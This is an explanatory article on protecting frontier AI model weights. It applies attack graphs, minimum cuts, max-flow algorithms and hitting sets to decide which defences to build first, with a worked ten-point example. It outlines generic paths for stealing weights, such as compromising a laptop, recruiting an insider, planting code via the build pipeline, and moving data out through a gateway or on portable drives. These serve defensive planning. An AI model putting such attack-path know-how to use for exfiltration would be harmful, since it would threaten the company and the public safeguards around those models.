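# Choke points and minimum cuts as a way to decide which protections for AI model weights come first

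## Model weights, attack paths and attack graphs

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. To steal the weights of a frontier model, one that matches or beats the most capable models of its day, an attacker has to complete a series of steps, such as getting into the company's network, obtaining an administrator's password, finding the weights and copying them out of the network. Many different series are possible, and many share steps. Security engineers can draw all the series they know of in one diagram and look for the smallest or cheapest set of steps they could block to stop every series in it. In graph theory, such a set is called a minimum cut. A company that cannot build every protection to the highest standard at once can use this method to decide which to build first.

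### Why a copy of the weights is worth stealing

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, is the usual starting point for this problem. Its account of a thief's motives begins with the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. The weights also embody the data and algorithmic improvements behind them, and a rival would need all of this to reproduce them. Someone who stole the weights would need only the model's architecture (the structure it had before training) and computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

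A stolen copy also runs without the monitoring and usage restrictions that a developer puts on its own service, and nobody can recall it. By 2024, RAND could cite at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Most data theft involves material such as customer records, e-mail and source code, which sits in many places and which many employees have to read to do their jobs. Weights are a single asset, up to terabytes in size for the frontier models that RAND considered, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent. Most people who use the weights also never need to read them. They send the model an input and get an output, so a company can put a copy-resistant interface between the users and the file. The architecture is much harder to protect, since an engineer can memorise it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*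 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds the same difficulty with research know-how in general, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Weights give a defender far more narrow spots to guard than know-how spread across a workforce does, because they exist in few places and have to leave as a very large flow of data.

Two things weaken that advantage. Commercial models have to be online almost constantly, which limits how far a company can isolate the machines that hold the weights. And the number of legitimate readers is small only if the company makes it small. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

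### RAND's inventory of attacks

An attack vector is a method an attacker can use for one step of an attack, such as a stolen password. To list these vectors, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and searched published sources for attacks that had worked. They kept a vector if they found evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The final list has 38 vectors in nine categories.

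Four of the categories cover familiar digital intrusion: running unauthorised code, abusing someone else's credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main defences, for instance by finding a less well guarded copy of the weights. The rest cover attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (wiretaps, or signals that leak from hardware), physical entry, the supply chain, and people, whom an attacker can bribe, extort or plant as job candidates. The attacks vary widely in difficulty, from using a $180 USB cable that can give its owner full remote control of a device to a military takeover.

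RAND also sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with all the abilities of the classes below it. Each class has a matching security level, which a system reaches if it can likely thwart attackers of that class. For the top level, RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so.

| Security level | Attacker class | Attackers it should thwart |
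|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

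The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector is for each class. They rated eight vectors as likely infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only against criminals could leave all eight open without noticing. In 2024, RAND concluded that no organisation could yet achieve SL5.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, cross-industry group founded in 2025, wants to make that top level reachable by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out version 0.1 of its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They assume attack operations comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with state infrastructure and budgets of up to $1 billion. They think states might mount such operations because a model that can automate AI research could speed up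 every later advance in AI.

Distillation differs from the rest of RAND's 38 vectors because it requires no access to the stored weights. It means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which produces an imitation rather than a copy of the original. American security agencies said in September 2026 that six AI firms based in China had used it on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND counted both distillation and theft of the weights as threats. A diagram whose end point is possession of the weights covers only theft, and securing the weight file does little against distillation.

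### Why a list does not set priorities

A list of vectors helps a security team notice what it has forgotten, but deciding what to buy first is a separate task, as the 2022 break-in at LastPass illustrates. LastPass sells a password manager, a program that keeps passwords in encrypted vaults, and used it internally. The attacker wanted the company's cloud backups and needed the keys to decrypt them. Four engineers had access to the corporate vault that contained those keys, and TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineers home computer* describes how the attacker targeted one of them and got in through that engineer's home computer.

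The engineer's home computer ran a media program with a flaw for which a patch had been available for more than two years. The attacker used the flaw to run code on the machine and install a keylogger, which records what a person types. The keylogger captured the engineer's master password after the engineer had passed the multifactor check, which was meant to make a stolen password useless. The attacker then opened the vault and exported the notes that contained the keys. The attacker copied five pieces of a LastPass database between 8 and 22 September 2022, according to the privacy regulator of Alberta, Canada (Alberta OIPC).

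RAND correctly files this breach under two vectors, the exploitation of a flaw that already has a patch and the expansion of illegitimate access. A manager who read only the first might spend next year's budget on updating the software on employees' home computers. But the attacker could have reached the engineer's home computer with a phishing e-mail or a doctored cable, or could have bribed any of the four engineers. The attacker would still have needed to get the keys and copy the backups, so money spent on defending those later steps helps against all of these openings. Even a perfect vault might not have been enough, though, because according to TechTarget the attacker was choosing between the vault and another place to look for the keys.

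RAND's researchers acknowledged this gap. They rated each attack vector in isolation and listed an attacker's ability to "creatively string these attack vectors together" among the things their ratings left out. Reasoning about these combinations requires drawing how the vectors connect.

### Attack graphs

An attack path is a complete sequence of steps from no access to possession of the weights. An attack graph shows all the modelled paths together. Its points are positions an attacker can hold, such as "can run code on the engineer's home computer", and its arrows are the steps that lead from one position to another. Each step has preconditions, which must be true before the attacker can take it, and results, which are true afterwards. The preconditions of the keylogger step at LastPass were that the attacker could run code on the engineer's home computer and that the engineer typed the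 master password there. The result was that the attacker knew the password, which was a precondition for opening the vault. The analyst marks one or more points as starts and one or more as goals, and every route along the arrows from a start to a goal is an attack path.

Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, write this as

$$G = (S, \tau, S_0, S_s, L).$$

The set $S$ contains the states, and $\tau \subseteq S \times S$ contains the pairs of states connected by a single step. The intruder starts in a state in $S_0 \subseteq S$ and has succeeded in any state in $S_s \subseteq S$. The labeling $L$ gives the basic facts that are true in each state. An attack is a finite sequence $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ that starts in $S_0$, ends in $S_s$, and has each pair of consecutive states in $\tau$.

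Authors disagree about what a point should stand for. Wachter (2023), in *Graph Models for Cybersecurity*, compared 70 named types of graph. In some, each point is the state of an entire network. In others it is a single condition, a machine, or an exploit (a way of taking advantage of a flaw). Deleting an arrow therefore means different things in different graphs, and a result about one type needs checking before anyone applies it to another.

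Practitioners were still drawing attack graphs by hand long after researchers began to formalise them. Jha and colleagues describe red teams, specialists who test a system by attacking it, covering whiteboards from floor to ceiling with these graphs. The work was tedious and error-prone, and it became impractical for graphs with more than about a hundred points.

*A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) proposed having a computer assemble the graph. Phillips and Swiler worked at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, and credited the basic idea to their colleague Fred Cohen. They complained that the scanning tools of the day checked each machine for a "laundry list" of risky settings but gave little indication of how an intruder might combine them. Their proposed system takes as input a library of attack templates (generic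 steps with their conditions), a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. It works backwards from the attacker's goal, looking for templates whose result matches what the attacker needs.

In Phillips and Swiler's small example, an attacker wants a user account on a machine M but can physically touch only another machine, B, and owns a boot CD. One template covers remote login without a password between machines on which the same user has accounts. Another covers taking over a machine that the attacker can touch and restart from a disc. The attacker has to combine the two to get into M, by restarting B from the CD, becoming its administrator, and using a legitimate user's account there to log in to M. Phillips and Swiler pointed out that a program that combines known steps this way can find attacks that nobody has described before. They had not yet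 generated a graph of realistic size, and they warned that the templates and the network description would be very valuable to an attacker who obtained them.

In 2002, researchers used model checking to generate complete attack graphs automatically. A model checker is a program that tests whether a formal model of a system has a stated property. If the model doesn't have the property, the checker produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that ends in a violation. The researchers stated the property as "the intruder never reaches the goal", so each counterexample was an attack. An ordinary model checker stops at the first counterexample, so they modified theirs to find every reachable state from which the intruder can still get to the goal, and to keep only those states and the steps between them.

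*Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprints a test of the program on a small network with two machines behind a firewall, an intrusion detection system and four kinds of elementary attack. The intruder's goal was to gain administrator rights on the machine with the database without setting off an alarm. Each elementary attack was a rule stating what must be true of the intruder and the network beforehand and how each changes afterwards. The program built the attack graph from these rules, and the researchers proved that the graph contains every attack the model allows. In *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) and its companion papers, the group also studied how to choose a smallest sufficient set of defences and found the problem computationally hard.

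The guarantee of "every attack that the model allows" covers only attacks that use what someone has entered into the model. If nobody entered the old media program on the engineer's home computer, the graph shows no path through that program, however good the software that draws the graph. Jha and colleagues themselves assumed that a large network has holes that even the most diligent administrator has missed.

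A company that guards model weights has to ration its protections. RAND's benchmark systems call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and the cost and effort rise steeply with each level. The experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which matter most. If a company can make only a few controls very strong, an attack graph lets it calculate which ones to choose. It is unclear how far the company can trust the result, because RAND's researchers assume that some attackers already have methods unknown to security experts.

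## Shared steps, choke points and minimum cuts

A security team with an attack graph usually looks first for hubs, the systems that most paths run through. Attackers can sometimes go around a hub, and they need only one path. A strict choke point is a system or step that lies on every path, so perfect protection there stops every modelled attack. A cut set is a group of steps that closes every path when the defender blocks all of them, even though each step alone may block only a few paths. Every attack graph has a cut set, because the set of all possible first steps is always one, but many graphs have no strict choke point.

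In the security industry, "choke point" often means a hub. Cyentia, a research firm that analyses security data, uses the term for entities where multiple attack paths converge on the way to critical assets. In one data set, it found about 2% of exposures at such points, and it recommends focusing on them to anyone who wants quick improvements. That may be good advice, but an entity can meet this definition even if some attack paths bypass it.

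### A ten-point example

The graph below is illustrative. Its systems are typical of an AI company, but the costs are invented and a real graph would be far larger. The attacker starts at s with no access and wants to reach t, where they have the weights outside the company. The points between s and t are an engineer's laptop (L), an insider administrator (A), the build pipeline that turns source code into running software (B), the identity system that decides who has which access rights (I), the weight store (W), an inference server that runs the model and so holds a copy of the weights (R), the gateway between the company's network and the internet (G), and removable media such as portable drives (M).

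| Step | What the attacker does | Cost of blocking | Paths that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| s→L | Takes over an engineer's laptop | 10 | 3 |
| s→A | Recruits an administrator | 7 | 3 |
| s→B | Breaks into the build pipeline | 8 | 1 |
| L→I | Uses logins found on the laptop to control the identity system | 4 | 3 |
| A→I | Uses the administrator's rights to control the identity system | 3 | 3 |
| B→R | Hides code in software that the pipeline installs on the inference server | 3 | 1 |
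| I→W | Issues a login for the weight store | 6 | 4 |
| I→R | Issues a login for the inference server | 6 | 2 |
| W→G | Moves the weights from the store to the gateway | 8 | 2 |
| R→G | Moves the weights from the inference server to the gateway | 8 | 3 |
| W→M | Copies the weights from the store to a portable drive | 6 | 2 |
| G→t | Sends the weights out through the gateway | 5 | 5 |
| M→t | Carries the drive out of the building | 2 | 2 |

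The costs could be in money, staff time or lost convenience, as long as they share one unit. "Blocking" a step means that the attacker can no longer take it at all, which overstates what most real controls achieve. Each step also requires only the position it starts from, whereas many real attacks require two or more things at once.

Seven paths lead from s to t:

1. s–L–I–W–G–t
2. s–L–I–W–M–t
3. s–L–I–R–G–t
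4. s–A–I–W–G–t
5. s–A–I–W–M–t
6. s–A–I–R–G–t
7. s–B–R–G–t

A system's shared-path count is the number of paths that pass through it. In a graph without loops, this equals the number of ways to reach the system times the number of ways to go on from it to the goal. The attacker can reach I in two ways and go on from it in three, so I has a count of six. The gateway G has five; W has four; L, A and R have three each; M has two; and B has one. No intermediate system lies on all seven paths, so the graph has no strict choke point.

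A company with money for one project would probably choose I. Making the identity system perfectly secure would close six of the seven paths, but the attacker could still break into the build pipeline, plant code on the inference server and send the weights out through the gateway. Closing six paths would help a great deal against attackers who picked one at random and never tried another, but someone who has spent months studying the company will look for the path that is still open.

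The count also depends on how finely the analyst draws the graph. Suppose the analyst replaces the single laptop with ten, each with the same two arrows and costs. Now 33 of the 34 paths pass through I, so its share rises from 86% to 97%, even though the route through the build pipeline is as open as before.

Identifying hubs is still useful. Securing I would leave attackers only one route, which is easier to watch than seven. A company can also turn a hub into a strict choke point by closing the routes around it. Blocking M→t leaves five paths, all through G, and blocking B→R leaves six, all through I. The side routes that a shared-path count ranks last are therefore sometimes the ones to close first.

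### The cheapest cut set

$V$ is the set of points, $E$ is the set of arrows and $c(e)$ is the cost of blocking arrow $e$. A cut set is a set $C \subseteq E$ that contains at least one arrow from every path from $s$ to $t$. Its cost is the sum of $c(e)$ over its arrows, and a minimum cut is a cut set with the lowest cost.

A more convenient way to find cut sets is to divide the points into two groups. Take any group $X$ that contains $s$ but not $t$. Every path has to leave $X$ somewhere, so the arrows that lead out of $X$ form a cut set. Arrows that lead back into $X$ can stay open. Every cut set that has no superfluous arrows comes from some choice of $X$, so a search through these groups cannot miss the minimum. The eight intermediate points of the example can each go on either side, which gives $2^8 = 256$ divisions. Five of them are natural places for a company to draw the line:

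| Where the defender draws the line | Steps to block | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At first entry | s→L, s→A, s→B | 25 |
| Before the identity system and the inference server | L→I, A→I, B→R | 10 |
| Before the weights | I→W, I→R, B→R | 15 |
| Before the exits | W→G, R→G, W→M | 22 |
| At the exits | G→t, M→t | 7 |

The exits are the cheapest of these five, but there are 251 other divisions. To show at once that none of them is cheaper, we can treat each arrow as a pipe whose capacity equals its blocking cost, and push as much water as possible from s to t. The water doesn't represent anything in a real attack. We can send 2 units along s–L–I–W–M–t, 2 along s–L–I–W–G–t and 3 along s–B–R–G–t without exceeding any pipe's capacity. This exactly fills L→I (4 units), B→R (3), G→t (5) and M→t (2), and the other pipes have room to spare.

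Every cut set contains an arrow from every path, so all 7 units have to cross it. Its arrows must therefore have a total capacity, and so a total cost, of at least 7. Blocking G→t and M→t costs exactly 7, so no cut set costs less.

Sealing off the hub by blocking both ways into the identity system, L→I and A→I, also costs 7, but it closes only six of the seven paths. The path through the build pipeline stays open, whereas the cut above closes all seven for the same money.

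The cheapest cut set here depends less on the invented costs than on the choice of goal. The cost of blocking G→t could rise from 5 to 8 before another cut set, made up of L→I, A→I and B→R, matched the total at 10. But the company may also want to stop an attacker from controlling the weight store or the inference server, where the attacker might run the model without copying it. Blocking the exits does not prevent this, so the cheapest cut set becomes L→I, A→I and B→R.

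### From Soviet railways to a theorem

Minimum cuts have a military origin. In October 1955 the mathematician T. E. Harris and the retired general F. S. Ross wrote a secret report for the US Air Force on the railways of the western Soviet Union and its satellite states. *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (Schrijver, 2012) shows that Harris and Ross were interested in how to stop the freight, although textbooks usually present the problem as moving as much of it as possible. The Pentagon declassified their report in 1999, at Schrijver's request.

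In *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities*, Harris and Ross (1955) objected to how specialists then treated a rail network, as a bundle of separate through lines. They argued that an air force could cut every line in such a bundle and traffic might still get through by other routes. A company that blocks one step of each past break-in on file runs the same risk. Suppose the past attacks are s–L–I–W–G–t and s–B–R–G–t, and the company blocks W→G and B→R. The next attacker can join the first half of one attack to the second half of the other and take s–L–I–R–G–t.

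Harris and Ross used railway divisions, the districts that ran the trains, as the points of their network, because using individual junctions would have made it unmanageable. The network had 44 points and 105 links. They found a way to move 163,000 tons a day from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. They also found a line across the map, marked "The bottleneck", where the links could carry a total of 163,000 tons a day. Because the two figures matched, no traffic plan could move more, and no other line separating the origins from the destinations could have less capacity. When they tried destinations in Germany instead, the maximum fell to 152,000 tons a day and the bottleneck moved to the Oder River.

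Harris and Ross's numbers measured how much traffic each rail link could carry, whereas the numbers on an attack graph measure what each step costs to block, but the calculation is the same. They rejected an exact computation for their railways partly because they couldn't get data accurate enough to justify it. Blocking costs in security are hardly better known, so the precision of a minimum cut on an attack graph calls for similar caution.

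Two of Harris's colleagues at RAND proved that the match was no accident. Ford and Fulkerson, in *Maximal Flow Through a Network*, showed that the largest possible flow always equals the cost of the cheapest cut set, a result now known as the max-flow min-cut theorem. A flow assigns to each arrow $(u,v)$ an amount $f(u,v)$ between 0 and $c(u,v)$, such that at every intermediate point as much flows in as flows out. The theorem states that

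$$\max_f \; \text{value}(f) \;=\; \min_{X:\, s \in X,\; t \notin X} \;\; \sum_{u \in X,\; v \notin X} c(u,v),$$

where the value of $f$ is the net amount that leaves $s$. One half of this is the argument about water above, that no flow can exceed the cost of any cut set. The harder half is that some flow always reaches the limit. It guarantees a defender that every minimum cut comes with a proof, in the form of a flow, that anyone can check by addition.

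The theorem extends to several attackers and several targets, provided that any attacker reaching any target counts as a loss. To apply it, the analyst adds one point before all the attackers' starting points and another after all the targets. The theorem can fail when each attacker's access counts as a loss only for a particular target. Ford and Fulkerson gave a small network with such pairs in which the smallest disconnecting set has a total capacity of 4 but the largest flow is 3. A company with two research teams, each entitled to its own model's weights but not to the other's, would be in this position. It would still have a cheapest set of blocks, but it couldn't count on a matching flow to prove that the set was the cheapest.

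### Counting separate paths

If every step costs 1 to block, the theorem becomes an older result about paths, which the topologist Karl Menger published in 1927 as a lemma in an article on curves. In the version for attack graphs, the smallest number of steps that must be blocked to close every path equals the largest number of paths that share no step. The same is true of intermediate points if no single step leads straight from start to goal. The smallest number of intermediate points that must be blocked to close every path then equals the largest number of paths that share no intermediate point.

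Schrijver recounts in *Paths and Flows* that the Hungarian graph theorist Dénes Kőnig did not believe Menger's theorem when Menger told him about it, and promised to stay awake until he found a counterexample. The next day he greeted Menger with the words "A sleepless night". Menger's published proof did have a gap in the case where every point of the graph belongs to the starting set or the target set, and Kőnig supplied the missing argument. Each of the two theorems can be derived from the other.

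Menger's theorem gives defenders a quick test for strict choke points. If two paths share only their start and goal, securing any single system or step cannot block both. In the example, s–L–I–W–M–t and s–B–R–G–t are two such paths, so no investment in a single system will be enough, however many other paths run through it.

### How to compute a minimum cut

Trying every division of the points soon becomes impossible, since each additional point doubles their number. Listing every path is no better: twenty stages in a row with two alternatives at each already make more than a million paths. Ford and Fulkerson (1957), in *A Simple Algorithm for Finding Maximal Network Flows*, gave a method that needs neither list. It keeps track of how much more could move from each point $i$ to each point $j$,

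$$a_{ij} = c_{ij} - x_{ij} + x_{ji},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the capacity of the arrow from $i$ to $j$ (zero if there is none) and $x_{ij}$ is the present flow along it. The last term allows the method to cancel flow that it sent the other way earlier.

1. Start with no flow, so that $a_{ij} = c_{ij}$ everywhere.
2. Label $s$. From any labelled point $i$, label each unlabelled point $j$ for which $a_{ij} > 0$, and note that it was reached from $i$. Continue until $t$ has a label or no further point can get one.
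3. If $t$ has a label, follow the notes back to $s$. The result is an augmenting path. Find the smallest $a_{ij}$ along it and send that amount: subtract it from each $a_{ij}$ on the path and add it to each $a_{ji}$ in the opposite direction. Erase the labels and go back to step 2.
4. If $t$ has no label, stop. The flow is as large as possible, and the arrows from labelled to unlabelled points are a minimum cut.

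Here is one possible run on the example:

| Round | Augmenting path | Amount sent | Total flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s–L–I–W–G–t | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | s–A–I–W–G–t | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | s–A–I–W–M–t | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | s–B–R–G–W–M–t | 1 | 7 |

The fourth path includes a step from the gateway, G, to W, although the graph has no such arrow. After round 3, the arrows I→W and G→t are full, while M→t has room for one more unit. The first two rounds sent 5 units from W to G. Round 4 brings 1 unit to G from the build pipeline and inference server, so 1 of those 5 units can leave W through the portable drive instead. A method that could only add flow would have stopped at 6, and a reader could have wrongly concluded that a cut set costing 6 might exist.

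In the fifth round, labels spread from s to L, A and B, from A to I, from I to R, from R to G, back from G to W, and from W to M. They can't reach t, because G→t and M→t are both full. Only t is unlabelled, so the minimum cut consists of G→t and M→t. The flow differs from the one in the earlier proof but has the same value.

The same reasoning proves the theorem whenever the costs are whole numbers. When the labels stop spreading, every arrow leading out of the labelled group must be full and every arrow leading into it must be empty, or another point would have received a label. The net flow out of the group therefore equals the total capacity of the arrows leading out. The method has to finish because each round adds at least 1 to the total flow, which has a limit. If the analyst always picks an augmenting path with as few arrows as possible, the number of rounds also has a limit that depends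 only on the size of the graph, not on the costs.

### Protecting a whole system

Budgets are often set for whole systems, such as replacing the identity system or rebuilding the weight store, but the method so far can block only steps. Ford and Fulkerson's 1957 paper includes a way to block systems too, which is to replace the system's point with an entry point and an exit point. Arrows into the system now lead to the entry point, and arrows out of it start at the exit point. A new arrow runs from the entry point to the exit point, and its cost is the cost of protecting the system. Protecting the identity system then means blocking the arrow from its entry point, I-in, to its exit point, I-out, and the algorithm needs no changes.

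The company can use this device to work out how little a better identity system must cost to belong in the minimum cut. If perfect protection of I costs $p$, the company must still close the route through the build pipeline, where the cheapest step to block is B→R at 3. The total is $p + 3$, compared with 7 for blocking the exits. Securing the identity system is therefore part of the cheapest plan only if it costs less than 4, and at 4 the two plans tie. The company could not have worked out this threshold from the shared-path count of six out of seven.

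The company can also consider only systems, and not steps, by giving every original arrow a prohibitive cost and every system a cost of 1. The algorithm then finds the smallest number of systems that covers every path, already known from Menger's theorem to be two. Six pairs qualify: I and B, I and R, I and G, W and R, W and G, and G and M. The identity system (I) and the gateway (G) each appear in three of the pairs, so a company that has to begin before it has settled on a plan could reasonably begin with either. However, a company that chose W and R would not need to perfect either one.

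### MITRE's choke-point score

One widely available method also ranks attack techniques by "choke point", but it measures something different. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used. Defending against all of them is impractical, according to the *Top ATT&CK Techniques* project page of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, MITRE's research partnership with security teams and vendors. The Center therefore ranks techniques by three criteria: how often attackers use them (prevalence), whether they are choke points, and how many public detection rules and protective measures exist for them (actionability).

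The project's *Top Attack Technique Methodology* defines a choke point as a technique at which many others converge or diverge, and whose removal would disrupt an attacker. Analysts read threat reports and counted, for each technique, how many others came before it and how many came after. Picus Security, a company that built the rankings into its product, specifies that these are techniques directly before and directly after. The score is a weighted sum,

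$$C = w_b\,u_b(x_b) + w_a\,u_a(x_a),$$

where $x_b$ and $x_a$ are the two counts and the weights $w_b$ and $w_a$ add up to 1. Each function $u$ turns a count into a number between 0 and 1. It is 0 up to a lower cut-off, rises in a straight line, and stays at 1 above an upper cut-off, so that one technique with an enormous count cannot distort the scale. Whoever uses the formula chooses the cut-offs and decides how many "after" techniques are worth one "before" technique.

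The project's example of a likely choke point is process injection, in which an attacker runs code inside another program's process. Many techniques lead into it and many follow from it. Defacing a website is the opposite, because few techniques lead into it and none follow. According to the methodology, this part of the work is "highly subjective" because analysts examined each technique by hand.

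The project designed the score for techniques in general, but it can also be applied to the systems in the ten-point example. The scores here use equal weights and cut-offs at 1 and 2, the smallest and largest counts. The identity system has two neighbours on each side and scores 1, so it ranks first, as it did in the shared-path count. The weight store, the inference server and the gateway score 0.5. The laptop, the administrator, the build pipeline and the removable media score 0, even though the build pipeline is the way around the identity system and the removable media's exit belongs to the minimum cut.

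This happens because the score uses only a technique's immediate neighbours. It ignores whether an attacker could get from the techniques before it to the techniques after it by another route, so it can identify hubs but not cut sets. The project team appears to know this, since both the methodology and Microsoft, a partner in the work, propose graphs of all viable attack paths as a future improvement.

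Actionability makes the ranking even less like a minimum cut. The methodology gives the example of rootkits, software that hides an intruder's presence. It found no detections or protective measures for them in its sources, and suggests that most defenders spend their resources on techniques that are easier to detect. That is sensible for a team deciding which alarms to write next month. But in a minimum-cut calculation, a step that is hard to block stays in the graph with a high cost, and the defender still has to block it if every alternative costs more.

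### The opposite meaning of "cut set"

Engineers who study accidents in power stations and spacecraft use "cut set" in almost the reverse sense, to mean a combination of failures that causes a disaster. They draw fault trees, diagrams that start with the disaster, called the "top event", and work down to the basic events that could cause it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the 1981 handbook as the field's leading technical source. EPRI (2026), the American electric power industry's research institute, still teaches this meaning of "cut set".

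PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a help page for reliability software, defines a cut set as any group of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. A cut set is minimal if removing any one event would make it insufficient. If the top event requires all the basic events together (an AND gate), the only minimal cut set contains all of them. If any one event is enough (an OR gate), each event is a minimal cut set by itself.

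If theft of the weights is the top event and successful attack steps are the basic events, the minimal cut sets of the fault tree are the seven attack paths. One of them is s→B, B→R, R→G and G→t, because an attacker who succeeds at all four steps steals the weights. A cut set in the graph-theory sense contains at least one step from each of the seven paths.

A company that guards model weights may employ both network security staff and reliability engineers, so the two vocabularies can be used side by side. A reliability engineer who reports that the smallest cut set has four elements is warning that the shortest attack has four steps, but a network analyst could take it to mean that the company needs to buy four protections. In the example, the shortest attack goes through the build pipeline. It has four steps, while the others have five, and blocking any one of the four would stop it.

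## Attacks that need several things at once

Unlike the steps in the ten-point example, many real attack steps require several things at once. For example, a company may set up the servers that hold its weights to run only code marked as genuine with a secret signing key. To run their own code there, an attacker needs both the key and access to the system that deploys software to those servers.

Suppose a thief can get at the weights in two ways. One is to use an administrator's credential (a). The other is to sign malicious code with a stolen signing key (k) and install it through deployment access (d). In both cases the thief also needs an outbound channel (e) that can carry the weights out of the company. If + means "or" and letters written together mean "and", theft requires

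$$T = e\,(a + kd).$$

The cost of blocking is 6 for e, 3 for a, 2 for k and 4 for d. These numbers are invented, like those in the ten-point example. Blocking a and k costs 5 and stops both attacks, because a thief without an administrator's credential needs the signing key. An ordinary minimum-cut calculation does not find this plan.

### Why the minimum cut goes wrong

An analyst might draw a, k and d as three arrows from the start to a point called "has the weights", and e as an arrow from there to the goal. The calculation counts every route along the arrows as an attack, as if the signing key alone were enough. Blocking a, k and d would total 9 and blocking e would total 6, so the result would be to block e.

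The analyst could instead let each point stand for everything the attacker holds so far, as Jha and colleagues do. That graph correctly shows that the attacker needs both k and d. But it has several arrows for the same theft, because an attacker can steal the signing key before or after getting deployment access. To block a and k, the company has to delete both arrows at the start and again at the point where the attacker already has deployment access. An ordinary minimum cut counts all four deletions, 10 in total, even though protecting the key once protects it in every situation. The minimum cut is therefore e again, at 6.

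The same overcounting happens whenever one control blocks many arrows. An update that removes a flaw from 500 laptops might be a single project, but it deletes at least 500 arrows.

### Hitting sets

The defender can fix this by listing what each attack needs. The two attacks here need {e, a} and {e, k, d}, and the defender has to deny the attacker at least one item from each list. A set that contains at least one item from every list is called a hitting set, and the defender wants the cheapest one. The cut sets in the previous section are also hitting sets, with one list for each path.

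Jha and colleagues labelled each arrow of their attack graph with the attacker's action, or left it blank if the arrow stood for some other change. They called a set of actions "realizable" if some complete attack uses exactly those actions, and "critical" if the intruder cannot succeed without at least one of them. A set is therefore critical exactly when it shares at least one action with every realizable set, so finding the fewest actions to remove is a hitting-set problem.

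They also proved the reverse, that any hitting-set problem can be turned into an attack graph. Suppose the problem has $m$ lists drawn from $n$ possible actions. Each list gets its own row of $n$ points between the start and a common goal, with one point for each action. If an action is on the list, the arrow into its point is labeled with that action. The other arrows are blank, including the last one in each row, which leads to the goal. An intruder who follows a row uses exactly the actions on its list, so a critical set for the graph is a hitting set for the lists. The graph has only $mn + 2$ points, so a fast method for attack graphs would also give a fast method for hitting sets.

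Computer scientists already knew that the hitting-set problem is NP-complete. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and such a method would also solve many other hard problems quickly. An analyst can check a security plan by deleting the arrows it blocks and seeing whether the goal is still reachable. Finding the smallest plan may take far longer, whereas an ordinary minimum cut is quick to compute even in a large graph.

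It is also easy to find a plan in which every block is needed, by starting with all the available blocks and dropping each one that turns out to be unnecessary. But such a plan can still be a poor one. For example, a plan that blocks a and d needs both blocks but costs 7.

### The greedy algorithm and its bound

Jha and colleagues proposed a greedy algorithm that picks the action occurring in the most realizable sets, removes it from the graph, and repeats until no attack is left. This is close to the shared-path count in the previous section, except that it recounts after each choice. In the ten-point example, a version that picks systems instead of actions would choose the identity system and then any system on the one remaining path, for a total of two, the fewest possible.

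The algorithm comes with a guarantee. If no action belongs to more than $m$ realizable sets, the result has at most

$$H_m = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}$$

times as many actions as the smallest critical set. That factor is about 2.9 for $m = 10$ and 7.5 for $m = 1000$. Unfortunately, a small graph can contain an enormous number of attacks. Jha and colleagues drew one in which the attacker can use or skip each action in a row. With 20 such actions, one action can belong to more than half a million sets, and the guarantee weakens to a factor of about 14. Blocking all 20 actions would hardly be worse.

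They demonstrated the analysis on the earlier two-machine network, where the intruder is after the database machine. The four kinds of attack were:

- an overflow in the remote-access program sshd, which gives administrator rights at once
- a flaw in the file-transfer service that makes one machine trust others
- a remote login that uses this trust
- a local overflow that turns an ordinary user into an administrator

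The intruder could succeed without the sshd overflow but needed the other three kinds of attack, so blocking any one of those three made the database machine safe. Blocking only the sshd overflow left the machine vulnerable, but the intruder could then no longer avoid setting off an alarm.

A larger example in *Scenario Graphs and Attack Graphs* (Sheyner, 2004) shows that an attack graph can shrink greatly and still contain a successful attack. Removing one way to capture a user's login details and one local overflow cut the graph from 362 states to 66, but the intruder could still succeed. The greedy algorithm found that removing one action, a scan of the internal network through a misconfigured web proxy, prevented every attack in the graph.

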